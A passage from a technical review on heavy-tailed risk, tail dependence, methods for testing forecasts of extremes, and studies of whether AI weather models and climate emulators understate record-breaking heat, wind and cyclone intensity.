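Chen and Wang accept that losses are limited by the finite amount of money in the world, but they warn that capping the distribution can give varying or misleading results. With γ = 1.5, the average loss is 21 if losses are capped at 1,000 units and 227 if they are capped at a million. The average depends on the cap, and the loss data usually contain no information about where the cap should be. If a contract limits the payout, that limit supplies the cap and the average is meaningful. Without such a limit, the historical average is a poor guide too. With γ = 1, the average of a thousand draws is typically about 8 and the average of a million is about 15, because larger samples contain larger disasters. Averages from the exponential model would settle near 1 and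 look reassuringly stable.

The variance already becomes infinite at γ = 0.5, and the total of many independent losses then keeps their heavy tail instead of becoming approximately normal. In *The Unholy Trinity*, Kousky and Cooke (2009) looked for this effect in US insurance data from 1980 to 2006. When they added up crop insurance payments for random groups of ten counties, the tail became thinner. Flood claims, adjusted for local income, kept much the same tail even in groups of 50. An insurer that simulated those floods with a light-tailed model would overestimate how much spreading its policies across the country protects it.

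### Losses that arrive together

Kousky and Cooke also found that extreme wind claims and extreme flood claims in Florida between 2002 and 2006 tended to occur in the same county and month. The two kinds of damage are often unrelated, since a river can flood without a storm, but a severe hurricane causes both.

An insurer that covers wind and flood might be able to pay for a 1-in-100-year loss of either kind, but not for both in one year. The table gives the annual chance that both losses occur, under three assumptions about how dependent they are on each other. Each loss has the same distribution in all three cases.

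| Dependence between the two losses | Both beyond their 1-in-100 level | Both beyond their 1-in-10,000 level |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| Normal, correlation 0.5 | 1 in 770 | 1 in 430,000 |
| Student-t, correlation 0.5, three degrees of freedom | 1 in 300 | 1 in 32,000 |

If the last row is the truth, a model that treats the losses as independent understates the insurer's chance of ruin 33-fold. A model with normal dependence does much better at the 1-in-100 level, where it is wrong by a factor of about 2.5, but at the 1-in-10,000 level the factor is 13. The factor grows because the tail dependence χ is zero for the normal model but positive for the Student-t. With ν degrees of freedom and correlation ρ, *Statistical Modeling of Spatial Extremes* (2012) gives the Student-t value as

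$$\chi = 2\,T_{\nu+1}\!\left(-\sqrt{\frac{(\nu+1)(1-\rho)}{1+\rho}}\right),$$

where $T_{\nu+1}$ is the distribution function of a Student-t variable with ν + 1 degrees of freedom. With ν = 3 and ρ = 0.5, χ is 0.31. However rare the wind loss, the flood loss is then equally extreme nearly a third of the time.

The last two rows have exactly the same Kendall rank correlation, so checking the correlation would not distinguish them. Riasat (2026), in *When Marginals Match but Structure Fails*, proved that matching each variable's own distribution does not constrain how the variables move together, and proposed comparing covariance matrices as a remedy. That comparison would catch a model that treated correlated losses as independent, but Riasat acknowledges that it cannot detect a mismatch in tail dependence.

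A model that includes some tail dependence can still give inaccurate risk estimates. Gupta and Deo simulated a reinsurance network of 20 firms exposed to ten heavy-tailed risks and trained three methods on 1,000 observations. They then used each method to estimate every firm's losses in an event that had a 0.5% probability and put all 20 firms under stress. For the firm with the largest error, the median error was 47% for a Student-t model, 25% for an estimate based only on the stressed cases in the sample, and 15% for a generator that learned from the sample's extremes which risks become large together. Gupta and Deo deliberately chose a true dependence without the symmetric form that the Student-t model assumes. These errors are absolute, so they show that the wrong dependence can make estimates much less accurate, but not that it always understates losses.

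Generative models do not always miss joint extremes. In *Capturing Unseen Spatial Heat Extremes Through Dependence-Aware Generative Modeling*, Liu et al. (2025) trained a GAN to reproduce how heat extremes cluster across a map. On simulations withheld from training, it matched the pairwise dependence of extremes more closely than a baseline model did.

### How far a heavy-tailed fit can overshoot

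The comparison so far assumes that the analyst knows the true γ, which no real analyst does. The usual large-sample formula for the standard error of a maximum-likelihood estimate of γ is $(1+\gamma)/\sqrt{k}$, where $k$ is the number of exceedances. At γ = 0.3, a standard error of 0.15 requires about 75 exceedances. With 20, the standard error is 0.29, about as large as γ.

| Shape used | 1-in-100 level | 1-in-1,000 level | ES beyond the 1-in-100 level |
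|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the model) | 4.6 | 6.9 | 5.6 |
| 0.15 | 6.6 | 12.1 | 9.0 |
| 0.30 (the truth) | 9.9 | 23.1 | 15.6 |
| 0.45 | 15.4 | 47.5 | 29.9 |

An estimate of γ that is one standard error too high roughly doubles the 1-in-1,000 level. The result is 24 units too high, a larger absolute error than the exponential model's, which is 16 units too low. The table overstates the uncertainty somewhat because it holds the scale fixed. In practice, a fit that overestimates γ tends to underestimate σ, and the two errors partly cancel. Still, the level rises at an increasing rate with γ, so overestimating γ changes it more than underestimating γ by the same amount. Even with 75 exceedances, the 95% confidence interval for γ runs from about 0.01 to 0.59, which barely excludes the exponential tail and includes values that imply infinite variance.

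More data do not always show how heavy a tail is. Kousky and Cooke applied the Hill estimator, which estimates the tail index from the largest observations, to US property damage from natural disasters between 1960 and 2007. The estimate changed so much with the number of observations included that they could not tell whether only the variance was infinite or the mean was too.

So a generative model isn't necessarily wrong if its γ is lower than that of an extreme value fit. But the extreme value fit has the advantage of showing its uncertainty, because the analyst can consider the whole range of γ when making a decision, whereas a generator produces samples from only one tail.

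### When the decision does not change

The same generator could be adequate for pricing one contract and useless for pricing another, because some payments depend much more on the far tail than others. The far tail barely affects an insurer that pays each loss only up to a limit of 3 units. Its expected payment per exceedance is 0.95 under the model and 1.11 in truth, an error of 14% that an ordinary safety margin might cover. For a reinsurer that covers everything beyond 10 units, the true expected payment is 0.056 per exceedance, about 1,200 times the model's figure.

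Estimates of relative losses can also be robust to a tail that is too thin. In Gupta and Deo's network, when every firm was under stress, all three methods estimated how concentrated the expected losses were across firms with a median error below 1%, because errors in the overall size of the losses largely cancelled. A regulator could have used any of the three to find out whether a few firms would bear most of the damage, but not to set those firms' capital.

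An error in the tail can also leave a decision unchanged because the options are far apart. Suppose an engineer needs a defence that withstands the 1-in-1,000 event, and can choose between a cheap one that holds up to 5 units and an expensive one that holds up to 50. The engineer would choose the expensive one under every tail shape in the table above. If a third design held up to 10 units, it would be judged adequate under the exponential model, but under the true distribution about one exceedance in 100 would overwhelm it.

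## How can one tell whether a model's tail is wrong?

One can compare a model's extremes with those that occurred, but few are on record. Analysts often make the problem worse by looking only at disasters, which makes even good forecasts look too mild, or by relying on scores that mostly reflect ordinary days. Better tests exist, but they have too little data near the most extreme events on record. To test a model on events more extreme than those, researchers have to set up a problem to which they already know the answer.

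### How many cases a test needs

Suppose an event has probability $p$, and an analyst estimates $p$ by counting how often the event occurs in $n$ independent cases. The count averages $np$ and, for a rare event, has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{np}$. The standard error of the estimate, as a fraction of $p$, is therefore about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}.$$

Reducing this to 10% takes 100 events on average, so $n = 100/p$. That is 100,000 cases for $p = 0.001$, or 10,000 years of data for a 1-in-100-year flood.

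If the event never occurs, the analyst can still put an upper limit on $p$. The chance of seeing no events is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$, so $3/n$ is a 95% upper bound. An 83-year record with no flood above some level is compatible with a probability as high as 3.6% a year, or a return period as short as 28 years.

The amount of real data limits how well a model's tail can be checked, so drawing more samples from the generator does not help. Researchers often get more real data by pooling locations. *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) tested weather models on outcomes that broke the record for a grid cell and calendar month, and found 162,751 heat records in 2020 alone. But one heatwave can break records in many neighbouring cells, so the number of independent cases is much smaller.

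### The forecaster's dilemma

Suppose a town floods on 10 days out of 1,000. One forecaster predicts a flood every day. Another issues 20 warnings, 8 of which come true. On the 10 flood days, the first forecaster is always right and the second misses two. Comparing them only on those days ignores the other 990, on which the first is always wrong and the second is wrong only 12 times.

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) showed that the same thing happens with numerical forecasts. In its simulation, forecasters could predict only a third of the variance of a quantity with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Over all cases, the best possible forecast had a mean squared error of 0.67, compared with 6.96 for a forecast that always added 2.5 to it. On the largest 5% of outcomes, the exaggerated forecast had the lower error, 1.61 against 2.12.

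*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, a 2023 paper, points out that even a calibrated forecast appears too mild when cases are selected by their extreme outcomes. In the simulation, when the outcome is 3, the best possible forecast averages only 1, because much of an extreme outcome is usually bad luck that no one could have predicted. Finding that forecasts were too low on record-breaking days therefore doesn't by itself show that the model is wrong. The bias is small when the quantity is highly predictable but can be large otherwise.

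One remedy is to select cases by the forecast instead of the outcome. In the simulation, outcomes average 1 both when the best forecast is 1 and when the exaggerated forecast is 3.5, which exposes the exaggeration. Zhang and colleagues ran such a check on cases where the forecast exceeded the record, and it supported their main finding. But a model that never forecasts a record provides no cases to check, so analysts also need to compare the number of extremes forecast with the number observed.

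Another remedy is to score every case but give more weight to the tail. Simply multiplying an ordinary score by a weight for extreme outcomes brings the dilemma back, since forecasters can then improve their scores by exaggerating the probability of extremes. The threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score (twCRPS) avoids this by weighting the levels at which it checks the forecast. If $F(z)$ is the forecast probability that the outcome is at most $z$, and $y$ is the actual outcome, the score above a threshold $r$ is

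$$\mathrm{twCRPS}(F, y) = \int_r^{\infty} \big(F(z) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le z\}\big)^2\, dz,$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{y \le z\}$ is 1 if $y \le z$ and 0 otherwise. Lower is better. On a day when nothing extreme happens, the forecast still pays for any probability it put above $r$. With $r$ at the level that 5% of outcomes exceed, the exaggerated forecast in the simulation scored 0.575 and the best one 0.018.

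### Why averages barely register the tail

In the same simulation, a forecast that used no current information scored 0.019, almost as well as the best one. The twCRPS can expose gross exaggeration, but it gives reasonable forecasts only slightly different scores. The expected penalty for a wrong forecast at each level is the squared difference between the forecast and true probabilities, which is tiny when both probabilities are small.

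The exponential model in the previous section understated the probability of the 1-in-100 exceedance by a factor of about 200. If losses pass the model's threshold in 5% of cases, its expected twCRPS above that threshold is less than 0.1% worse than the true distribution's.

The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the density the forecast gave to the outcome. It depends on ratios instead of differences and is more sensitive. In tests by Lerch and colleagues, the ordinary logarithmic score distinguished a normal distribution from a heavier-tailed Student-t much more often than weighted scores with a threshold far out in the tail did. However, the logarithmic score requires a density, and many generators, including GANs, produce only samples.

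No average score can reliably identify the shape parameter $\gamma$ itself, as Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, proved. Their result covers every proper score, meaning one whose expected value is best when the forecast is the true distribution. Let $G$ be the true distribution, let $F$ have a heavier tail, and mix a little of $F$ into $G$:

$$F_\lambda = (1-\lambda)\,G + \lambda F.$$

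The mixture has the tail of $F$ however small $\lambda$ is, because almost all sufficiently extreme values come from $F$. But as $\lambda$ shrinks, the mixture's expected score approaches that of the true distribution. A forecast can therefore have a completely wrong $\gamma$ and a score arbitrarily close to perfect. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024) proved in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* that using several scores together does not solve the problem.

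The theorem concerns the extreme limit, and with a tiny $\lambda$ the mixture might be wrong only at levels no analyst needs. Brehmer and Strokorb point out that high quantiles are easier to assess. Suitable scores exist for a quantile, and for expected shortfall when the forecaster also states the VaR. An analyst can therefore test the 1-in-200 loss in principle, given enough data, even though no score can identify $\gamma$.

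Distances between whole distributions have a similar weakness. Bouabid, Souza and Ferrari (2025), in *Score-based generative emulation of impact-relevant Earth system model outputs*, used the Wasserstein distance to compare a climate emulator with the physical model it imitates, and took a distance below half a standard deviation as a sign of a good match. This distance is an average over all outcomes, so making the most extreme 0.1% too mild by ten standard deviations would add only 0.01 standard deviations to it, one-fiftieth of their cut-off. They recommend comparing quantiles to assess the tails.

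Root-mean-square error can even favour the milder model. Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, explain that it penalizes a forecast twice for misplacing a storm, once where the forecast put it and once where it occurred. A smooth forecast with no storm is penalized only once, for missing it.

### Tests aimed at the tail

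A quantile plot compares the model's quantiles with those of the observations. If the model's tail is too thin, the points at the extreme end move away from the diagonal. The plot shows the direction and size of the error, but these extreme points are also the least reliable. The largest value in an 83-year record has a 90% chance of being somewhere between a 1-in-28-year event and a 1-in-1,600-year event, so the last point can be far off the diagonal even if the model is perfect. The plot also leaves out timing, so separate plots for two rivers would not show whether they flood together.

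For forecasts of particular days, analysts often use precision and recall. Precision is the share of warnings that come true, and recall is the share of events that the model warned of. The forecaster who issued 20 flood warnings has 40% precision and 80% recall. The one who warned every day has 100% recall but only 1% precision, so reporting both measures avoids the dilemma. Recall divided by precision gives the number of events forecast per event observed, and a value below one means the model forecasts too few extremes. Even then, the model may not be at fault, because the best single-valued forecast varies less than the outcomes do. Neither measure accounts for how far an event exceeds the threshold, and neither works for a generator whose storms have no dates.

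Allen and colleagues developed a more complete test, tail calibration, for forecasts that give a whole distribution. It checks separately whether extremes occur as often as forecast and whether they are as severe. For a threshold $t$ and forecasts $F_1, \dots, F_n$, the occurrence ratio is

$$\frac{\text{number of outcomes above } t}{\sum_{i=1}^n \big(1 - F_i(t)\big)}.$$

A ratio above one means that the forecasts make exceedances too rare. To check severity, the analyst takes each outcome $y_i$ above $t$ and computes

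$$z_i = \frac{F_i(y_i) - F_i(t)}{1 - F_i(t)},$$

the forecast probability that an exceedance would be no larger than the one that occurred. If the forecasts are right, these values spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the tail is too thin, too many of them are close to 1.

For the exponential model, about 5.5% of exceedances would have a $z$ above 0.99, instead of 1%. With 100 exceedances, an analyst would see five or six such values instead of one, which is strong evidence that the model's tail is too thin. With 20, the analyst would see about one, which could easily be chance.

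Allen and colleagues applied the test to 81,548 rainfall forecasts for 112 stations in central Europe. They compared two ways of correcting the forecasts, one based on a logistic distribution, which has an exponential tail, and one based on the GEV. The logistic version had an average score about 1% better, but its tail was clearly too light. The GEV version did much better in the tail, though its exceedance rate at the highest threshold was still slightly suspect (p = 0.04). About one observation in 200 exceeds that threshold, 15 mm in a day, so even this large dataset tested only fairly moderate extremes. In *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025) found that three kinds of model for UK wind speed all failed such tests, including the most flexible kind, which was generative.

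Tail calibration also has limits. The analyst must choose a threshold, and the test handles only one quantity at a time. A forecaster who issued the correct long-run distribution every day would pass, even though the forecasts would give no warning of any particular storm.

Banks test VaR by counting violations, the days on which losses exceed it. The standard test comes from Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*. If there are $N$ violations in $T$ days and the model's stated violation rate is $p$, the test statistic is

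$$LR = -2 \ln \frac{(1-p)^{T-N}\, p^N}{(1-N/T)^{T-N}\,(N/T)^N}.$$

The test compares how well the stated and observed violation rates explain the number of violations. At the usual 5% significance level, the analyst rejects the model if the test statistic exceeds 3.84. Over 250 trading days, about a year, a 99% VaR should have 2.5 violations on average, and the model passes with one to six. With none, it fails for being too cautious. If the true violation rate is 2%, twice the stated rate, the model still passes about 76% of the time.

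The Kupiec test also does not measure the size of violations, so a model could pass while badly understating expected shortfall. It does not detect clusters of violations either, and *GARCH-UGH* (2021) describes a separate test for those. Newer methods need plenty of data too. In simulations in *On E-Backtesting* (2026), they required from a few hundred to several thousand observations.

### Testing beyond the record

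All these tests need observed extremes. Engelke and colleagues note that any guarantee beyond those extremes depends on further assumptions. This is a problem for gray swans, which are physically possible events too rare to appear in the training data. Researchers imitate this problem in two main ways.

The first test is to remove a class of extremes from the training data and then see how the model handles them. For a weather model, researchers might train one copy on data without any strong tropical cyclones and another on the full data, then have both forecast one of the deleted cyclones from the conditions a few days before it. If only the first copy fails, the missing examples are the likely reason, but if both fail, the storm may be hard to forecast. Zhang and colleagues cite a study in which a weather model forecast tropical cyclones better when its training data included them.

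The result depends on which events the researchers remove. If they delete cyclones from one ocean only, the model can still learn from similar storms in another. Learning from similar storms elsewhere may be why the AI model GraphCast did well at predicting Dubai's unprecedented rainfall of 2024.

Removing every strong cyclone from the training data is a fairer test of forecasting than of sampling. The removal changes the distribution the model is supposed to learn, so a generator that learned the remaining data perfectly would never produce a strong cyclone. A real record, by contrast, may lack an extreme event by chance.

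The second design suits generators better. Researchers run a physical model for a very long time, train an emulator on a short slice of the simulation, and treat the remaining years as the truth. If the simulation covers 100,000 years and the slice 100, the remaining years give the probability of a 1-in-1,000-year event with a standard error of about 10%. For a 1-in-10,000-year event, the standard error is about 32%, so even this reference is imprecise.

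Researchers need to repeat the experiment with many slices, because the emulator's tail could depend strongly on whether its slice contains a very rare event. They can also fit a GPD to each slice. If the emulator's estimates are no better than the GPD's, its extra complexity has not improved the extrapolation.

Neither design can establish that a model's tail matches the real one. The removed cyclones actually happened, whereas a true gray swan may be stronger than any of them or develop in a way no one has observed. In the long simulation, the emulator is compared only with the physical model's tail, so an emulator that matched it perfectly would also reproduce its errors. Even for events that did happen, the result can depend on the reference data. Messori and colleagues report that conclusions about cyclone intensity forecasts can reverse when researchers check the forecasts against specialists'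 storm-by-storm estimates instead of ERA5.

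## Do AI weather forecasts understate record-breaking events?

AI models that issue a single forecast usually predict too few record-breaking events, and their forecasts of the records that do occur tend to be too mild. Newer models that issue a range of possible forecasts predicted about the right number of heat records in 2022. But these models still underestimate the peak winds of tropical cyclones, which are also too low in the ERA5 data they learn from.

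### Single forecasts

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) is the most comprehensive published test. It compares three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). All four give a single value for each place and time. The paper counts a value as a record if it is more extreme than any in ERA5 for the same grid cell and calendar month from 1979 to 2017, roughly the AI models' training period. In 2020, land outside Antarctica had 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, as well as the 162,751 heat records mentioned earlier.

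Over all days, the AI models were mostly more accurate than HRES. All three had smaller errors for wind at nearly every lead time, and all but Pangu-Weather also had smaller errors for temperature at most lead times. For record-breaking events, however, HRES had the smallest errors for heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time, and its advantage was largest in the first few days. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in data from 2018 and across seasons and climate zones.

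The AI models mostly underestimated how extreme record-breaking weather would be. Their forecasts were too cool on record hot days, too warm on record cold days and too calm on record windy days. In forecasts made two days ahead, the error grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if the forecasts had a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data. HRES also slightly understated heat and wind records, but its error for cold records was nearly constant.

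The AI models also forecast too few records. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this for 2022, with a newer AI model, Aurora, in place of FuXi. The table gives the number of records forecast per record observed, over lead times of one to ten days.

| Model | Heat | Cold | Wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics-based) | 1.52 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
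| GraphCast | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| Aurora | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Pangu-Weather | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

HRES forecast about the right number of cold and wind records but 1.5 times as many heat records as occurred, and 65% of its heat-record forecasts were false alarms. Only 29% of Aurora's heat-record forecasts were false alarms, but it missed 73% of the heat records, while HRES missed 47%. Which model is better therefore depends on how much harm a miss does relative to a false alarm. HRES generally did best when Biegert and colleagues measured errors only on observed records. But at longer lead times it did worst on a score that includes false alarms and can weight them three times as heavily as misses.

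The AI models also tend to miss the same records. In 2022, GraphCast missed 91% of wind records, Pangu-Weather 96% and Aurora 90%, so at least 77% must have been missed by all three. A forecast of no wind record is therefore little more reassuring when all three models agree on it. Zhang and colleagues inferred that the models fail together from positive correlations between their record forecasts, but this is weak evidence, since accurate models would also forecast records at the same places and times.

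### Is this smoothing or a failure to extrapolate?

The AI models' mild forecasts could come from training on squared error, which favours averages over extremes. Averaging an ensemble of physics-based forecasts has the same effect. *Evaluating the skill of AI and physics-based models* compared GraphCast and Pangu-Weather with the mean of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for a series of storms that hit the UK in February 2020. All three tended to understate the storms' intensity, particularly more than five to seven days ahead.

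Zhang and colleagues took the steady growth of the error as evidence that AI models cannot extrapolate. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, object that even a perfect forecast of the average would show such growth. This is the forecaster's dilemma again, and a simple case shows how the shortfall grows. Let $y$ be the temperature's departure from normal, and suppose that the forecast is the conditional mean, that it explains a share $R^2$ of the variance, and that forecast and outcome are jointly normal. On days when the departure turns out to be $y$, the forecast averages $R^2 y$, so its average shortfall is

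$$(1 - R^2)\,y.$$

With $R^2 = 0.9$, the shortfall averages 1 degree on days 10 degrees above normal and 1.5 degrees on days 15 degrees above. An ideal forecast would therefore also produce a straight line, and only a slope steeper than $1 - R^2$ would be evidence of a cap.

But this does not explain why HRES did better. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, argue that HRES had smaller errors on records because it is a single physical run, which does not shrink towards the average. Under the assumptions above, however, a run drawn at random from the true range of outcomes would also average $R^2 y$ on those days, because the random part of the run is unrelated to the random part of the weather. Its typical error would be larger than that of the average forecast, so something else must have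 helped HRES.

Physical equations may be more reliable than AI models outside the historical range, as Zhang and colleagues argue. HRES may also have benefited from forecasting too many extremes, at least for heat. A third possible explanation is the choice of reference data. In the main comparison, Zhang and colleagues checked the AI models against ERA5 but checked HRES against ECMWF's operational analysis, the estimate of current weather that HRES starts from.

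Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the 2020 comparison on a coarser grid and varied the reference data. In two-day forecasts of heat and cold records in ERA5, all three AI models had smaller errors than HRES when checked against ERA5, but HRES had the smallest errors when all the models were checked against the operational analysis. HRES had also done best when Zhang and colleagues checked every model against the operational analysis, but that analysis comes from HRES's own system. For wind records, HRES had smaller errors whichever dataset defined the records or the errors. The case that AI models understate record intensity more than HRES does is therefore much stronger for wind than for temperature.

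To check against the forecaster's dilemma, Zhang and colleagues compared HRES with the operational version of GraphCast in cases where both had forecast a record, and HRES again had smaller errors. But this set was much smaller and left out every false alarm that HRES raised alone, so the check could not show whether HRES forecast too many records. When Van Velthoven and colleagues compared models on jointly forecast wind records, the AI models did better against ERA5.

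A forecast that understates records can still contain useful information about them. In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) converted each single forecast into a probability distribution, using the outcomes that followed similar forecasts from the same model. After this correction, GraphCast and FuXi were the most informative models for extremes in most settings, including at record thresholds. However, the correction used the same 2020 data as the evaluation, so the results show the models' potential rather than how well a correction would work on future records.

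### Storms missing from the training data

A local record is an imperfect test of extrapolation, because the training data may contain similar weather from elsewhere. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) ran a stricter test in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, one of the studies Messori and colleagues review. They trained one version of an AI model, FourCastNet, on the full data and another on data with all Category 3 to 5 cyclones removed, then tested the models on Category 5 storms, the strongest class. Both versions smooth their forecasts in the same way, so smoothing cannot explain a difference between them.

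The two versions were about equally accurate for global weather, but the one trained without strong cyclones could not forecast the Category 5 storms accurately. Its training data included many weaker cyclones, but it did not extrapolate from them. When Sun and colleagues removed strong storms in only one ocean basin from the training data, the model kept some skill at forecasting Category 5 storms there, which suggests that it had learned from strong storms in other basins.

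A much simpler experiment gave a similar result. According to Messori and colleagues, Scher and Messori (2019) trained a neural network on Lorenz-63, a chaotic system of three equations. The network reproduced the system almost perfectly when it was trained on the whole system, but performed very poorly in any region they had removed from the training data.

Transfer between regions could also explain a successful forecast of a real event. In April 2024, Dubai had about twice as much rain as the regional maximum in the training data, and GraphCast and AIFS, ECMWF's AI model, forecast it up to eight days ahead. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun et al., 2026) attributes this success to dynamically similar events in other parts of the world. The paper calls such transfer "translocation", as distinct from extrapolation to events stronger than any in the training data. If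 this explanation is right, an AI model might forecast a storm unlike any in a city's history, as long as a comparable storm has struck elsewhere, but it would be much less reliable for a storm stronger than any on record anywhere. One successful forecast cannot show how often translocation works, though.

Models can also forecast an unprecedented event at the right time and place but make it too mild. In July 2021, rainfall in the Chinese province of Henan broke the national hourly record. In forecasts started a few days earlier, GraphCast located the rain better than HRES did, but it understated the total even in forecasts started as the event began. In December 2022, a cold front in the US High Plains lowered temperatures by more than 34 °C in 12 hours. Three to four days ahead, AI models predicted the front's timing and position better than operational physics-based models did, but they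 did not reproduce its extreme temperature gradients. Messori and colleagues cite a suggestion that the AI models got the timing right because they had learned how fast such fronts typically move. Relying on typical behaviour may also have kept them from reproducing the extreme gradients.

### Do probabilistic models escape the problem?

Zhang and colleagues expected AI models that forecast a whole distribution to have similar trouble with record-breaking events, because they learn from the same historical data. Two studies from October 2026 tested this by comparing such models with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, a set of 50 runs from slightly different starting conditions. The AI ensembles mostly did better for heat.

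Wessel and colleagues tested GenCast, a diffusion model, and FGN (also called WeatherNext 2), which is trained on a score for whole distributions. In three-day-ahead forecasts for 2022, FGN predicted 1.03 heat records for each one observed, GenCast about 1.05, and the physics-based ensemble 0.68. The AI models also gave accurate probabilities for how far temperatures would exceed the old records. Depending on the lead time, 39–45% of observed records were hotter than every run in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for FGN and 11–21% for GenCast.

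Wessel and colleagues also applied a standard statistical correction to the physics-based ensemble. The correction reduced the share of observed records that exceeded every run to 9–16%, but the ensemble then forecast 1.39 records for each one observed, so it went from understating records to overstating them.

This test may be easier than it looks, because Wessel and colleagues defined records by the years 1979–2017. According to Van Velthoven and colleagues, the version of FGN behind the 2022 forecasts was trained on data through 2021, so its training data probably included some temperatures above those records. The AI ensembles also did less well against measurements from 5,778 weather stations. About half of the station records were hotter than every AI forecast. The physics-based ensemble did worse, with 62–63% of records hotter than all its forecasts.

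Van Velthoven and colleagues defined records as values beyond the 1979–2021 extremes, and also examined events that broke those records by larger margins. They tested four AI ensembles (FGN, ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast and a small version of GenCast). Measured against ERA5, all four scored better than the physics-based ensemble on heat and cold records at every lead time from two to ten days. But a model with good scores could still forecast the wrong number of extremes. The next table counts cases of heat more than two local standard deviations above the old record, at a lead time of two days.

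| Ensemble | Forecast per case observed |
|---|---|
| ArchesWeatherGen | 0.64 |
| FGN | 0.68 |
| U-Cast | 2.22 |
| GenCast-mini | 2.52 |
| ECMWF (physics-based) | 8.31 |

Two AI models forecast such heat about a third less often than it occurred, and the other two forecast it more than twice as often as it occurred. These ratios are very uncertain because only 28 observed cases were this extreme, and several may belong to the same heatwave. FGN's overall score for heat this extreme was 61% better than the physics-based ensemble's because it gave less probability to extreme heat that never came. For the 28 cases that did occur, its forecasts were 18% worse. For wind, the AI ensembles did not consistently do better, and some greatly overstated the extremes. Ten days ahead, FGN forecast winds beyond the same kind of threshold 5.3 times as often as they occurred, and the small GenCast 6.9 times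 as often.

The two studies also disagree about the physics-based ensemble, which forecast heat records too rarely in one and the most extreme heat far too often in the other. The reference data may explain part of this, since Wessel and colleagues mainly used the operational analysis and Van Velthoven and colleagues mainly used ERA5. For 2022, Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records over land in ERA5 and 795,818 in the operational analysis, but only 317,268 appear in both. A model can therefore appear to understate records when compared with one dataset and overstate them when compared with the other.

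### Cyclone winds and the fault in ERA5

Tropical cyclones are a harder test than heat because their most damaging winds cover a small area. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) evaluated three probabilistic AI models on 178 cyclones that reached hurricane strength. It tested GenCast and FourCastNet 3 on storms from 2021–2023, and FGN and an operational version of GenCast on storms from 2025.

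The AI models predicted the storms' paths well. Chalumeau and colleagues scored each ensemble by how much probability it gave to the storm's observed position. FGN beat ECMWF's ensemble on about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 with enough data to compare, and GenCast beat it on 78%. On 106 storms from 2021–2023, GenCast beat it on 68% and FourCastNet 3 on 58%. These scores use only the ensemble members in which the storm appears. The test also includes only cyclones that occurred, so it cannot show whether the models generate too many cyclones or too few.

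Peak winds were less accurate. In 2025, FGN and GenCast both underestimated the strongest winds at short and intermediate lead times, compared with the operational analysis, while ECMWF's ensemble stayed within 10% of it. Both models also had too little spread, so they understated the uncertainty. Selecting strong storms is unlikely to explain the difference, because the same selection applies to ECMWF's ensemble. Smoothing is also an unlikely explanation, at least for FGN, whose wind fields had more fine-scale variation than the analysis.

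A more likely explanation is the training data. ERA5 understates the maximum winds of cyclones, and for the 2025 storms its winds were further below the operational analysis than those of either AI model. A model that learned ERA5 perfectly would therefore make cyclones too weak, whatever its architecture or training method. FGN and GenCast were both fine-tuned on the operational analysis, but their distributions of wind and pressure remained closer to ERA5's. This resemblance does not prove that ERA5 caused the weak winds, but researchers could test whether it did by training the same model with and without ERA5.

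The flaw in ERA5 also affects forecast evaluation. When Chalumeau and colleagues used ERA5 as the reference for the 2021–2023 storms, ECMWF's winds appeared too strong. An analyst who relied on that comparison might wrongly adjust those winds downward.

The models did better at reproducing how wind and pressure vary together. Stronger cyclones have lower central pressure, and the rank correlation between wind speed and pressure was −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, compared with −0.88 in the operational analysis. An insurer who corrects the wind speeds might therefore not need to rebuild their relationship with pressure, although rank correlation does not measure tail dependence, which is how closely the two are linked at their extremes.

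### What the published studies cover

Messori and colleagues' November 2026 review covers 73 peer-reviewed studies comparing AI and physics-based forecasts of extreme weather. For extremes within the range of the training data, AI models usually do better on temperature and cyclone tracks. Results for heavy rain are mixed, and physics-based models tend to do better on the intensity of events. Only a handful of the studies explicitly address record-breaking events, and physics-based models generally do better in those.

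Almost all tests on records used single forecasts from models trained on squared error, so this conclusion is weak evidence about generative ensembles. The few published studies of such ensembles are promising, but the models' developers often wrote them, and none examines records systematically. The review excludes preprints, so it omits the October 2026 tests, which cover only one year of records. Physics World reports that Zhang's group is now testing probabilistic models in the same way as the earlier ones.

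Dam designers care most about record rainfall, but there is no comparable global test of how well AI models forecast it. Zhang and colleagues excluded rain because ERA5's rainfall data have large regional biases and depend heavily on resolution.

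## Can AI climate emulators tell how often the rarest weather occurs?

AI climate emulators can produce weather well beyond the extremes in their training data, but they often get its frequency wrong. In the most demanding test so far, which used a simulated climate, a simple correction made their estimates for very rare heat waves more accurate than those from extreme value fits. The record of real rainfall is too short for such a test, and the emulator ACE2 may underestimate how often the most extreme rainfall occurs.

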